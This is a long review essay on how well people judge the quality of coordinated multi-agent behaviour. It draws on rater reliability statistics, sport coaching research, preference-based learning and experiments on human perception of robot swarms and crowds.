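# Can People Reliably Judge the Quality of Coordinated Multi-Agent Behaviour?

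## What it means to judge a team's coordination

Coordinated behaviour is action by several agents, where the value of the actions depends on how they fit together as well as on how good each one is. An agent can be a footballer, a robot, a simulated car, or an AI program that acts on a computer. Many people have to judge such behaviour. Coaches compare line-ups before they pick one. Operators watch robot swarms, in which many robots follow local rules and together produce a group pattern, and decide when to step in. Companies pay raters to choose the better of two recorded behaviours, and developers can train machines on those choices. Engineers read the logs of AI agents that work together and try to judge how good the teamwork was.

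These people mostly lack an instrument to measure the quality of coordination directly, so someone has to look and judge. Psychology, sport science, robotics and AI evaluation have each studied how far to trust these judgments, usually without much reference to one another.

### Why a team is not the sum of its members

*The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994) defines coordination as "managing dependencies between activities". Two activities may need the same machine, one may need what the other produces, or both may have to happen at the same moment. Without dependencies, there is nothing to coordinate. If ten people each sort their own pile of letters, for example, adding up their output is enough to describe the group.

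In a search, how a team divides the work can matter more than how good each member is. Suppose two rooms hold the same number of objects, and two robots each find 90% of the objects in any room they search. If both search room one and miss objects independently, they overlook 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of its objects. They find 99% of room one and nothing in room two, which is 49.5% of the total. Two worse robots that each find 70% of the objects in a room would find 70% of the total if they took one room each, over 20 percentage points more than the better pair. The better pair would have found 90% if they had split up.

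Someone who watched either of the strong robots alone would see an excellent search. The fault is in how the two work together, so an observer has to watch both at once to see it.

The same thing happens when every member responds sensibly to feedback. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of AI agents play a guessing game in which each agent proposes a whole number and the sum has to hit a hidden target. The agents cannot see each other's guesses, do not know how many agents are in the group, and are told only whether the sum is too high or too low. Suppose ten agents overshoot by 10, and each lowers its guess by 2. The sum drops by 20, so the group is now 10 under. Each agent then raises its guess by 2, and the sum is 10 over again. The group can repeat this cycle forever, even though every agent corrects in the right direction. To make progress,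 some agents have to change their guesses while others keep theirs.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose a way to make "more than the sum of its parts" precise. Let X₁ and X₂ stand for what two agents do and Y for how the group fares. The information that the two behaviours together carry about the result splits into four parts:

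$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn}$$

Red is redundant information, which either agent would supply alone. Un₁ and Un₂ are the information that only the first or only the second agent supplies. Syn, the synergy, is available only from the two agents taken together. Pure synergy occurs when a lamp lights only if its two switches are in opposite positions and each switch is set by a fair coin flip. You cannot predict the lamp any better from one switch, but the two together determine whether it is lit. The robot search comes close to this, since knowing that one robot is in room one helps little unless you also know where the other went. In the guessing game, neither redundancy nor synergy alone predicted success. Groups did better when they had both, with a shared direction and different roles within it.

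Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single AI agents with teams across 260 configurations, keeping tools, instructions and computing budget the same. Teams ranged from performing 80.8% better than a single agent, on financial analysis that splits neatly into parts, to 70.0% worse, on planning where each step depends on the last. The researchers also criticise evaluations of such teams for measuring only final accuracy and not the process that produced it.

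### Recognising, comparing, diagnosing

"Judging a team" covers at least three tasks, and people who are good at one are not necessarily good at the others. Recognition means telling whether the agents coordinate at all, for example whether robots in the same building move independently or their movements depend on each other. Comparison means telling which of two teams works better together, often through a pairwise comparison, in which people choose the better of two behaviours without scoring them. Diagnosis means telling who or what made the difference.

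People can recognise that teams are coordinated and still misjudge which one coordinates best, because the team that looks most coordinated may not be the best at it. Two robots that follow each other closely through room one look very well coordinated, but their coordination serves no purpose. Players can likewise move as a unit in a way that does not suit the situation, which *A Multi-Level Interdependent Hierarchy of Interpersonal Synergies in Team Sports* calls a "non-functional" synergy. Malone and Crowston also observe that good coordination is often "nearly invisible", and that people notice coordination most when it breaks down, as when a plane sits on the runway because no gate is free.

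Diagnosis requires even more. In the search example, the strong pair obviously went wrong, but it is unclear which robot made the mistake, because either could have gone to room two. There may be no single culprit, which complicates failure attribution, the task of identifying the agent and the step that caused a team to fail.

Logs of single AI agents provide some evidence of the gap between detecting a fault and diagnosing it. For *ATBench*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) used software to generate 1,000 trajectories. A trajectory is a record of what agents did over time, as movement, video or, here, a written log. Each log was labelled safe or unsafe, and the unsafe ones had three further labels: where the risk came from, what the agent did wrong and what harm followed. Five reviewers checked the whole set and overturned 5 of the 1,000 safety verdicts and 165 of the roughly 1,490 diagnostic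 labels, or about 11%. These corrections measure the software's mistakes more than people's, but three annotators also labelled 50 of the unsafe logs independently. They matched the final labels 84.7% of the time on both the source of the risk and the harm, but only 67.3% of the time on what the agent had done wrong. The AI model GPT-5.4 correctly told safe from unsafe in 73.7% of logs and found the source of the risk in 33.6% of the unsafe ones. With a team's log, a judge would also have to decide which agent was to blame.

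Accuracy percentages from different tasks are not directly comparable, because the accuracy expected by chance differs. Random guessing gets half of all pairwise comparisons right on average, but it correctly identifies which of ten agents failed, and at which of fifty steps, only once in 500 tries.

### Agreement and correctness

Reliability and validity are easy to confuse. Reliability is how much judges agree with each other, or with themselves when they judge the same thing again. Validity is how closely a judgement matches what it is meant to measure, such as the true quality of a team.

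Suppose ten raters watch the strong pair of robots through a camera that shows only room one, and all ten call the search superb. Their reliability is perfect, but they are all wrong because they lack the same information. Raters who share a misconception can also agree and be wrong. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on classroom data, warns that annotators can agree closely on which pupils are engaged while their labels miss pupils who engage quietly.

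Agreement between two raters limits how high their average accuracy can be, but does very little to rule out low accuracy. If they answer a yes-or-no question about 100 items and agree on 80, then exactly one of them is wrong on each of the other 20. That makes 20 errors in 200 judgements, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 90%. If they are also both wrong on all 80 items where they agree, it is 10%.

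Eberhardt, Tekle and colleagues (2025), in *Application of video surveillance in preclinical safety studies in canines*, measured both agreement and accuracy in the same people. They asked 23 laboratory staff to watch 70 video clips of dogs in drug trials and name any symptoms, then compared the answers with each other and with the verdict of three experts. Overall agreement and accuracy were both substantial. At least 90% of answers were correct for vomiting and convulsions, compared with 56% for clips of dogs behaving normally. The staff missed very few symptoms but quite often reported one that was not there, a bias that an overall agreement figure would not reveal.

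Reliability also depends heavily on what raters are asked. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, had four senior pathologists assess the same 50 breast cancer samples. Observed agreement ranged from 96% on one feature to 10% on another. Similarly, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) found that raters of research papers reliably identified which agreement statistic a paper had used but agreed much less on whether the paper had misused it. Raters should likewise agree more on whether robots collided than on whether they worked well together. The same person's judgements can also vary. McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, cites work on bone density X-rays in which reliability coefficients for repeat readings by the same person ranged from 0.15 to 0.90.

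Raw agreement flatters raters, because some of it would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa takes that part out:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the share of items on which two raters agree, and p<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters watch 100 pairs of teams, with one team on the left of the screen and one on the right, and agree on the better team in 80 pairs. Each picks "left" 80% of the time. If they chose at random at these rates, both would say "left" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and both would say "right" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. Most of the 80% agreement comes from a shared tendency to pick "left", which may reflect better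 teams on the left or only habit. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives a more extreme case, in which an observer who answers "No" to everything still seems to agree with a colleague who often says "No".

Kappa can mislead in the other direction, by being low when raters agree on most items. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged whether individual remarks in peer reviews were correct. On 568 remarks by human reviewers, pairs of judges agreed 84.7% of the time, yet kappa was 0.12. Those figures imply a chance agreement of about 83%, which happens when nearly every remark gets the same verdict. Gwet's AC1, a statistic that estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.81 on the same data. The sample had too few incorrect remarks to determine whether the judges were reliable. McHugh points out that kappa's estimate of chance agreement assumes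 that raters guess on every item, which real raters do not do, and Zapf and colleagues advise against fixed cut-offs for "good" agreement. Kappa is best read alongside the raw agreement and how often each answer was given.

Fleiss' kappa allows more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha does too, and it also handles missing ratings and any type of scale. The intraclass correlation is for numerical scores, where a one-point disagreement should count for less than a five-point one. None of these statistics measures validity. Pooling many raters' judgements does not ensure validity either, because it averages out their random errors but keeps any error they share.

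### What to check a judgement against

Measuring the validity of a judgement requires a ground truth, an independent standard to compare it with. Jacob Cohen, who devised kappa in 1960, wrote that typically "there is no criterion for the 'correctness' of judgments", as quoted by McHugh. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) notes that a program or one careful person can count the messages an agent sent, while subjective features need several raters, who will often disagree. The quality of teamwork is mostly subjective, so researchers choose a substitute for the ground truth.

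The final result is the obvious measure of a team's coordination. It is easy to record and hard to dispute, but it depends partly on luck. A team that wins 60% of its matches against a rival still loses a best-of-five series about 32% of the time. Judges who know the result also tend to rate the play by it, even when luck decided the match. This error is called outcome bias.

Analysts use expected results to try to remove the effect of luck. In football, they give each shot a value equal to the share of similar shots that went in, and the sum is the team's expected goals. Six shots worth 0.3 each make 1.8 expected goals, whether three went in or none. But a good passing move that breaks down just before the shot adds nothing, and the values depend on which shots analysts count as similar.

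Researchers can also measure properties of the group itself. *Using Optical Tracking System Data to Measure Team Synergic Behavior* measures the synchronisation of the angles between players, ball and goal in football. Araújo and Davids (2016), in *Team Synergies in Sport*, suggest looking at whether the other players adjust when one fails to do their part, so that the team still achieves its goal. Such measures describe movement objectively but don't show whether it was any good. Riedl's guessing groups showed strong synergy over time even in the control condition, where the agents were poorly aligned. The right value also depends on the situation. Ni, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, scored recordings of real crowds at a festival in Lyon by whether properties such as speed, direction and spacing fitted a written description of the scene. The recordings scored 0.943 out of 1 against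 their own description, but 0.452 against a description of a different kind of crowd.

A simulator can score a team exactly and run the same situation thousands of times, but it scores only what its designer thought to include. Counting the objects found ranks the two search teams correctly, but it would give the same ranking if the winning team had blocked the fire exit.

The remaining standard is expert consensus, which comes closest to what people mean by quality but depends again on human judgement. Consensus also tends to exclude the hard cases. In the dog study, the three experts never all agreed on a clip that showed twitches, so the ground truth included no twitches and the accuracy figures don't cover them. Settling disputes instead of dropping them can make the results depend on the disputed labels. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared four ways of scoring AI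 agents against human labels. On one of its three criteria, the two human annotators had at first agreed on only 65% of cases. Leaving out the labels that needed a ruling changed the order of the four methods on that criterion, and the study does not rank them on it.

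## Three positions on human judgement of teams

None of these standards settles what good teamwork is, so researchers and practitioners still disagree about how far to rely on a person who simply watches. Some trust experienced observers. Others think that observers miss too much and fill in the rest from their own assumptions. A third group trusts human judgement only when it is structured, with defined categories, trained observers and narrow questions.

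### Trusting the eye

Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, described a program that animates a flock of birds without scripting their paths. Each simulated bird follows three rules: avoid collisions with nearby birds, match their speed and heading, and stay close to them. Reynolds admitted that the "success and validity" of the result were difficult to measure objectively. He pointed to some agreement with zoologists' statistics on real flocks and, "perhaps more significantly", to the many viewers who immediately recognised a natural flock. He did not test this in an experiment. *Assessing Human Judgment of Computationally Generated Swarming Behavior* (2018) noted that nobody had yet studied systematically how people identify swarming.

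The remark is close to conclusive for an animator, because the aim was a flock that looks real, but it is weaker evidence about a team with a job to do. Reynolds also observed that a flock gives a "strong impression of intentional, centralized control", although each bird acts only on what it perceives around it. So viewers who correctly recognise a flock may still be wrong about how it works.

In *Two Invariants of Human-Swarm Interaction*, Brown, Goodrich and colleagues (2016) claim that the "fundamental percept" for a person controlling a robot swarm, the basic thing they perceive and work with, is the swarm's collective state and not the individual robot. They argue that limits on attention and working memory prevent anyone from managing a large number of robots one by one. But robots that follow simple rules of attraction, alignment and repulsion tend to settle into a few stable patterns,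 which mathematicians call attractors because the group returns to them after a small disturbance. The model in the paper has two attractors: a flock, in which all the robots head the same way, and a torus, a ring that circles a roughly fixed centre. The operator therefore has to tell two states apart instead of following every possible arrangement. According to the paper, seeing 2% of the robots over 20 time steps, or 20% over two time steps, is enough to do this.

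If this claim is true, such patterns should exist, and people should be able to switch a swarm between them, identify them from a few robots, and adjust them. The researchers offer evidence for each of these consequences but concede that it does not prove the claim. For identification, the evidence is their own impression that the task is easy, plus a simple statistical program that classified the patterns with high accuracy. The program does not perceive anything, so its success shows that the information is there but not that people use it. The work covers only swarms that form geometric patterns on a plane. The researchers expect the idea to extend further, but AI agents that exchange text messages don't form a visible shape.

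In *Thin Slices of Workgroups*, Satterstrom, Polzer and colleagues make the boldest case that people can judge human teams. They argue that people reveal a lot when they interact, and that much of our social perception developed in small groups, so we should be good at judging such groups. They report that observers could judge how effective a group was from clips as short as ten seconds. Observers who tended to rely on intuition were no more accurate than reflective ones, and may have been less accurate. Satterstrom and colleagues also point out that team researchers had long used managers' ratings when they had no objective measure of performance, without checking whether managers rate accurately. Research on team coaches had not checked coaches' accuracy either, even though coaches choose how to intervene largely by how well they think the team is doing.

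Preference-based machine learning relies on the same premise. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how to train software from people's choices between short video clips of its behaviour, which makes it possible to teach behaviour that people can "recognize" but not necessarily demonstrate. *O-MAPL* (2025) applies the idea to teams, using stored comparisons between team trajectories. It warns that methods for single agents don't simply carry over, because what each agent should do depends on the others. The warning concerns the learning algorithm, and the method still takes people's preferences as its guide to good behaviour.

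To get from choices to quality, *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) uses a standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model. Let R(τ) be the true value of a trajectory τ, added up over its steps. The chance that a rater prefers τ to another trajectory τ′ is then

$$P(\tau \text{ preferred to } \tau') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\tau) - R(\tau'))}}$$

If two teams are equally good, the rater picks each half the time. If one is better by 2 points, the rater picks it 88% of the time. Under this model, raters can make only random mistakes, mostly on close calls. Suppose instead that raters add 3 points for a tidy formation, and that the tidier of two teams is really 2 points worse. They will see it as 1 point better and prefer it 73% of the time, and a machine that learns from their choices will rank the worse team higher.

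The paper also assumes a separate label for each agent, which records which of the two trajectories was better for that agent. With ten agents, one comparison needs ten labels, each about how the whole group's behaviour served one agent.

### Distrusting the eye

In 1986 the sport scientists Ian Franks and Gary Miller compared coaches to eyewitnesses of a crime. *Eyewitness Recollection of Sport Coaches* (Laird and Waters, 2008) explains the comparison. Witnesses to a crime are agitated, which makes their accounts less accurate, and a coach at an important match is under similar strain. A team game also has more players than anyone can concentrate on at once, so the coach attends to only some of the play, which biases the feedback players later get.

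Franks and Miller tested physical education students with no coaching experience on their memory for events such as shots, passes and crosses, and the students got 42% of the answers right. Extending this result to the quality of team play assumes that people build an overall judgement from the events they remember. A coach may forget who took the third corner and still be right that the defence kept losing its shape. People who trust the eye would reject that assumption, because they think the judgement forms during the match, from the pattern as a whole. But a coach who wants to tell players what to change does need to remember the events. The eyewitness argument is therefore stronger against people's ability to diagnose a team's problems than against their ability to compare teams.

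Another reason for distrust is that people may infer how a team behaved from how well it did. Staw (1974), in *Attribution of the "causes" of performance*, proposed that this could explain why, in a whole class of research on organisations, people's answers about how their group worked correlated with the group's results. Researchers had concluded from such correlations that good teamwork brings success. Suppose a member believes that good groups talk openly, and hears that her own group did well. She tells a researcher that the group talked openly, but she might have said it didn't after bad news. The correlation would then reflect her theory of performance "rather than actual events", as Evans (2002), in *Using a source monitoring technique to reduce the effects of performance expectations*, quotes from the version Staw published in 1975. Psychologists such as Guzzo, Wagner and colleagues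 (1986), in *Implicit theories and the evaluation of group process and performance*, call such beliefs implicit theories.

Evans explains how this can happen to an honest observer. When observers have to say whether a group did something, they rely on their memory of what happened and on a threshold for how familiar the behaviour must feel before they answer yes. Earlier experiments found that learning the group's result shifts this threshold but doesn't change the memory. When observers know a group was successful, careful planning feels familiar, so they need less evidence to report having seen it.

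The experimenter had told people in these experiments that the group did well, so they may have agreed only out of politeness. To address this, Martell, Guzzo and Willis (1995), in *A Methodological and Substantive Note on the Performance-Cue Effect*, told observers nothing about the result and let them form their own impression of the group. They concluded that the effect was real. If they are right, hiding the result from raters may not be enough, because a rater who has privately decided that a team is good may then remember good teamwork that didn't happen.

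An observer can reasonably infer something about a team's coordination from its results. Suppose half of all teams coordinate well and win 60% of their matches, while the other half coordinate poorly and win 40%. After a single win, the chance that a team coordinates well rises from 50% to 60%. An observer goes wrong by becoming much more confident than that, or by reporting the inference as something they saw. In the second case, a researcher who uses the reports to test whether teamwork leads to success will find that it does, partly because the observers assumed it.

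### Trusting it under structure

Some of the people who distrusted coaches' judgements by eye went on to develop a remedy called notational analysis, in which observers log events in fixed categories, by hand or on a computer, and work out the patterns afterwards. Franks, who also directed a training centre for Canadian Olympic footballers, got squad members who weren't playing to circle the pitch with clipboards and record what happened.

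On this view, an open question requires the observer to do too many things at once. A coach who has to say at full time how the team played must decide what counts as good play, watch for it, remember it and weigh it all up. Under notation, someone defines the categories beforehand, the observer records each event as it happens, the written record replaces memory, and the weighing comes last. The observer only has to recognise one kind of event at a time. This position therefore accepts part of the case for trusting the eye, that people are good at recognition, but rejects the idea that they can do everything else at the same time.

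Its supporters also think observers can learn to do better. Miller (1989), in *Observational accuracy in sport*, found that coaches remembered little unaided, but those who trained on video examples of critical events improved more than two comparison groups. Evans reduced the influence of the result on raters by teaching them to report only behaviour they specifically remembered, not behaviour that merely felt familiar. Instruction doesn't always help. Laird and Waters describe a 1980 study by Thornton and Zorich in which observers of a group discussion answered questions best when they had first learned what to focus on and which errors to avoid, but Franks and Miller found no significant difference when they tried the same instructions on a football match.

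Crowdsourcing, in which companies or researchers split a judgement into small tasks for many paid raters, also adds structure by asking easier questions and pooling many answers. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* reports that in some domains people found it easier to compare two clips than to score them, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning what they wanted. Pooling can make judgements more accurate. If 11 raters each have a 60% chance of picking the better of two teams, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 75% of the time. But if the worse team looks better, so that each rater has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right about 25% of the time. Pooling therefore helps only if the typical rater does better than chance on the question being asked.

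Structure can also change what is being judged. A count of completed passes doesn't show whether the passes suited teammates' runs. Analysts can define categories for how actions fit together, such as whether anyone covered the space a defender left. Using these categories takes more judgement than counting passes, so some of the original difficulty returns.

### Where the positions part

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because the researchers had different tasks in mind. Brown and Goodrich wrote about recognising a pattern, and Franks and Miller wrote about recalling the events needed for a diagnosis, so both accounts could be right. But the positions lead to different predictions on seven points. No researcher has given a view on all seven, so some of the predictions are inferred from a position's premises rather than taken from published work.

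| Point in dispute | Trust the eye | Distrust the eye | Trust it under structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does recognising coordination mean knowing whether it is good? | Yes, practised observers see both at once. | No, observers mistake neat movement for effective movement. | Only if observers know what the team is for and judge that separately. |
| Can observers separate good play from good results? | Ratings of play hardly change with news of the result. | Ratings follow the result, even when it is luck or an invention. | Ratings follow the result unless training or the procedure prevents it. |
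| Does expertise make judges of team play more accurate? | Experts are clearly more accurate than novices. | Experts are more confident but little more accurate. | Experts do better mainly on what they have trained to look for. |
| What happens to judgement as the number of agents grows? | Accuracy holds up, because people see the group as a whole. | Accuracy falls, because attention does not grow with the group. | Accuracy falls unless displays or summaries reduce what people must watch. |
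| Can people tell which member caused a team's failure? | Experienced observers usually can. | Observers often blame the wrong member. | Observers improve when they have a full record and check it step by step. |
| Do set questions and pooled raters make judgements reliable? | They add little to one good observer. | They raise agreement but leave shared errors in place. | They raise both agreement and accuracy. |
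| Do people's preferences between teams track how well the teams do? | Yes, people mostly prefer the team that performs better. | No, preferences follow style and appearance. | They do when raters compare teams on a stated goal and can see the behaviour that matters. |

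## Does recognising coordination mean knowing whether it is good?

There is solid evidence that people are good at visual recognition. They can take in some properties of a group at once, without inspecting each member. Psychologists call this ensemble perception, and they have found it for the average size of a set of objects, the average expression of a set of faces and the average speed of moving dots. It is harder to say whether someone who sees that a group is coordinated can also tell whether the coordination is good.

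### Seeing a crowd as one thing

Sweeny, Haroz and Whitney, in *Perceiving Group Behavior*, tested whether people can perceive which way a crowd is walking. Each walker was an animated figure made of 12 white dots at the head and main joints. A program generated crowds of 12 walkers with slightly different headings, then displayed only 2, 6 or 10 of them. Five experienced observers turned a single walker on the screen until it faced the way they thought the whole crowd was going. Their estimates were more precise with 10 walkers than with 2, so the observers were not relying on just one walker. This held even when the crowd appeared for only 200 milliseconds, which is too short for the eye to move from walker to walker.

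The observers also judged the average heading of a crowd of 12 walkers with varied headings more precisely than the heading of a single walker facing that average direction. Averaging can explain this. If people make independent random errors of typical size σ in judging each walker's heading, the typical error in the average of n walkers is σ/√n. An error of 6 degrees per walker shrinks to 2 degrees over nine walkers. The advantage disappeared when the researchers turned the walkers upside down, froze them or scrambled their dots, so it seems to depend on seeing whole bodies in motion.

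But an average leaves out how much the members differ. Ten people who all walk north have the same average heading as five who walk north-east and five who walk north-west. Sweeny and colleagues suggest that pooling may even make a chaotic group look unified. Pooling helps people see where a crowd is going, but it could mislead them when they judge how well the crowd holds together.

A school of fish has no skeleton to tie its parts together, so it is a better model of a team. Seiffert, Hayes and colleagues (2015), in *Motion perception of biological swarms*, turned recordings of 256 schooling fish into moving dots. Sixteen people memorised a short clip and then tried to pick it out from a pair, while randomly moving dots replaced some of the fish. In a second condition, each dot kept the path and speed of a real fish, but the researchers scrambled the school's pattern by shifting each dot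 a random distance. People chose the right clip 89.3% of the time with real schools and 80.5% with scrambled ones. To get three answers in four right, they needed only 7% of the dots (about 18 of the 256) to be fish with real schools, compared with 18% of the dots with scrambled ones.

People therefore use the relations between the fish, not only their individual paths. It is less clear how much of the school's structure they perceive. In a second experiment, four experienced observers judged which way a group of dots was moving. They needed 6% of the dots to be part of the pattern when the dots formed a rotating square, 12% when they came from a school of fish, and 14% when they were scattered at random and followed a spiral. Seiffert and colleagues conclude that people see a swarm much as they see any large, coherent flow, with no special mechanism for its internal structure. That structure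 partly determines whether the members fit together well.

### Recognising robot swarms

Walker, Lewis and Sycara studied three common behaviours of robot swarms in *Characterizing Human Perception of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* (2016). In rendezvous the robots gather at a point, in flocking they travel in a common direction, and in dispersion they spread out. People were good at recognising all three, and best at rendezvous.

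*Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, a doctoral thesis by Walker (2017), describes an experiment in which 72 people watched 24 videos, each with 2,048 simulated robots, some of which ignored their neighbours and moved at random. The share of random robots started at 50%. After each correct answer, it moved halfway towards 100% in the next video of the same behaviour (to 75%, then 87.5%), and after a wrong answer it fell. On average, the highest share at which people still recognised the behaviour was 85%, which leaves about 300 robots following the rules. This figure may be somewhat too high, because it uses each person's best result, which a lucky guess can raise. Longer viewing helped only with flocking, where the robots need time to align. Several people said they had let their eyes go out of focus and waited for a pattern to appear.

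Six of the videos showed only random movement, and people identified these correctly less often than any of the real behaviours. The comparison is a little unfair, because each real behaviour also appeared in easy versions and random movement has no easy version. Still, viewers sometimes reported coordination among robots that had none, which would be a problem if they were supervising the robots.

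*Assessing Human Judgment of Computationally Generated Swarming Behavior* varied the rules instead of adding noise. Thirty people watched 144 simulations of 100 dots that followed Reynolds's three rules at different strengths and speeds, and judged whether the motion looked like life-like swarming. The share who answered "swarming" ranged from about 5% to about 90%, so no case drew full agreement. Even in the 90% case, two viewers picked at random would give the same answer at most about 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

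The viewers' answers were not arbitrary, however. Earlier work had used mathematical measures to class some combinations of rules as swarming, and a majority of viewers agreed in all 90 of those cases. But some viewers called all of these cases swarming even at the slowest speed, while others mostly did so only when the dots moved faster. Two people can therefore see the same motion equally well and still give different answers, because "swarming" is a matter of degree and nobody has told them how much is enough. "Well coordinated" is at least as vague, so people could disagree about it for the same reason.

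The same people also judged whether the dots were grouped and whether they were ordered, that is, moving in the same general direction. They took longest to judge order, and many leaned towards the screen to do it. They judged swarming about as fast as grouping. The researchers suggest that people judge grouping and swarming from the whole picture but inspect individual dots to judge order. This fits the claim by Brown and colleagues that people perceive a swarm's collective state first.

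Seeing the whole display can also mislead viewers. When the dots attracted each other and aligned but did not repel, they merged into one, two or three clumps of overlapping dots. No simulated group could be tighter, yet generally no more than half of the viewers called these dots grouped. The viewers seem to have mistaken each clump for a single dot.

Viewers can also agree on something that isn't there. In *Collective expression* (St-Onge, Levillain and colleagues, 2019), choreographers designed movements for a small swarm of tabletop robots to convey emotions, and other people recognised some of the emotions as intended. These viewers correctly identified what the movements were meant to suggest, but the robots had no emotions. An impression of good teamwork could arise in the same way.

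### Orderly and wrong, untidy and on course

In the recognition experiments with robots and simulated dots, an answer was correct if it matched the rules that produced the motion. To judge whether the coordination is good, an observer who identifies the motion correctly still has to know what the robots are for.

Knowing the purpose may not be enough, because how a swarm looks now can be a poor guide to what it will do later. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) studied such a swarm in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*. The operator orders all the robots to take a heading, but each robot receives the order with a random error. Every two seconds, each robot then adopts the average heading of itself and its neighbours.

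Suppose an operator orders three robots in a row to go north, but they interpret the order as headings of 0, 30 and 90 degrees east of north, respectively. The end robots can sense only the middle one, while the middle robot senses both. After one round of averaging, their headings are 15, 40 and 60 degrees. After two they are 27.5, 38.3 and 50, and after three they are about 33, 39 and 44. The spread has fallen from 90 degrees to 11 in six seconds.

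An observer who judged these robots by how orderly they look would be wrong both early and late. At the start they look uncoordinated, but they are already moving towards agreement and need no help. If the operator loses patience and repeats the order, each robot misreads it again and the process starts over. Later they look excellent, in close formation and on almost the same heading, but that heading is about 39 degrees off course.

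Walker and colleagues use the term "neglect benevolence" for the idea that a swarm can do better if its operator leaves it alone for a while after a command. Designers usually assume that robots working independently do worse the longer their operator ignores them. To look for neglect benevolence, the researchers had 21 people steer 40 simulated robots around a square 100 metres across in search of 40 targets. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it at once, so the swarm had to stay together. Each person did the task with no communication delay, with a ten-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display of where the robots would soon be.

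| Condition | Average number of commands | Connectivity of the swarm | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Delay with predicted positions | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

Connectivity here means the second eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian matrix, which is zero when the swarm has split into separate parts and generally higher when the links between robots are denser. Delay made people wait to see what their commands did, and the swarms held together better. Walker and colleagues take this as support for neglect benevolence.

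The last column complicates that reading, because the better-connected swarms did not find more targets. Delay also makes steering harder, so the experiment can't show that cohesion was useless or harmful. But the researchers also compared missions by how often the operator ordered the robots to keep a set spacing. When the operator gave this order often, the swarms were better connected, but the number of targets found did not differ. In this task, at least, ranking the swarms by how well they held together would not have shown which ones searched better.

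### Knowing when to wait

Stronger evidence that waiting can pay comes from mathematics. Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, defined the idea formally and proved that it occurs in a class of linear systems. The swarm is moving towards one goal when the operator decides on another, and the question is when to give the command. If the aim is to arrive as early as possible, the total time is

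$$T(t) = t + S(x(t))$$

where t is how long the operator waits, x(t) is the state of the swarm after that wait, and S is the time it then needs to reach the new goal. Waiting helps as long as S falls by more than one second for each second of waiting. Suppose the swarm would need 40 seconds from its present state, but will drift within 10 seconds into a state from which it needs only 20. An immediate command takes 40 seconds in all, and a command after 10 seconds takes 30.

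*Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Sycara, 2016) gives examples with higher stakes. In one, an immediate command splits the swarm and only four robots reach the goal, but all of them reach it if the command is delayed. In another, robots have to change formation. A command after 10.0 seconds is too early, and the best time is after 20.6 seconds.

Nagavalli and colleagues thought operators had limited ability to find this moment, and proposed that software calculate it. A later experiment, reported in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015), compared people's timing with the optimum while a swarm changed shape. However, people learned to approximate the best timing, and displays that showed the variables the robots had to agree on could improve their performance.

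Sycara explains why people might need such a display. People recognise swarm behaviour from common heading, speed and closeness, but a switch between formations offers few of these cues. The operator needs to know when the swarm's current course brings it closest to a course for the new goal, and this is hard to see in the robots' movement. So being able to recognise a swarm does not by itself let people judge whether it is in a good state. They can learn to judge this, but the ability seems to come from experience with a particular system, and better displays help.

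### Predicting where a swarm will end up

Another test of understanding is to ask people what the swarm will do next. Walker showed 26 people 256 simulated robots for 30 seconds at a time and asked them to draw, on a touch screen, the outline the swarm would have at the end. They could revise their drawing as they watched. He scored each drawing by its overlap with the real outline:

$$A = \frac{\text{area inside both outlines}}{\text{area inside at least one outline}}$$

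Average scores were 65.8% for dispersion, 43.1% for rendezvous and 40.0% for flocking. Rendezvous was the easiest behaviour to recognise, but by this measure it was much harder to predict than dispersion. Walker warns that the same error lowers the score more when the shape is small. If the real outline is a circle with a radius of 10 metres and someone draws one of 11 metres, the score is 83%. If the real radius is 2 metres and someone draws 3, the same one-metre error gives a score of 44%. This favours dispersion, because a dispersed swarm covers the most ground.

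The timing of the predictions is more informative than the ranking. Predictions from the first half of the trial scored 63.1% for dispersion, almost as high as the overall average, but only 25.4% for flocking. Until a flock settles on a direction, people have little idea where it will end up. A supervisor who needs to step in early has to judge the swarm at this stage.

In a later study, *Characterizing Motion Prediction in Small Autonomous Swarms* (2023), people followed a swarm on a screen until it passed out of sight, then clicked to estimate its movement while it was hidden. The scheme controlling the robots made little difference to how people perceived the swarm. If this holds more widely, people may learn little about how the robots are controlled from watching a swarm move, and they may need to know that to judge what the robots will do in a new situation.

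### Showing the group instead of its robots

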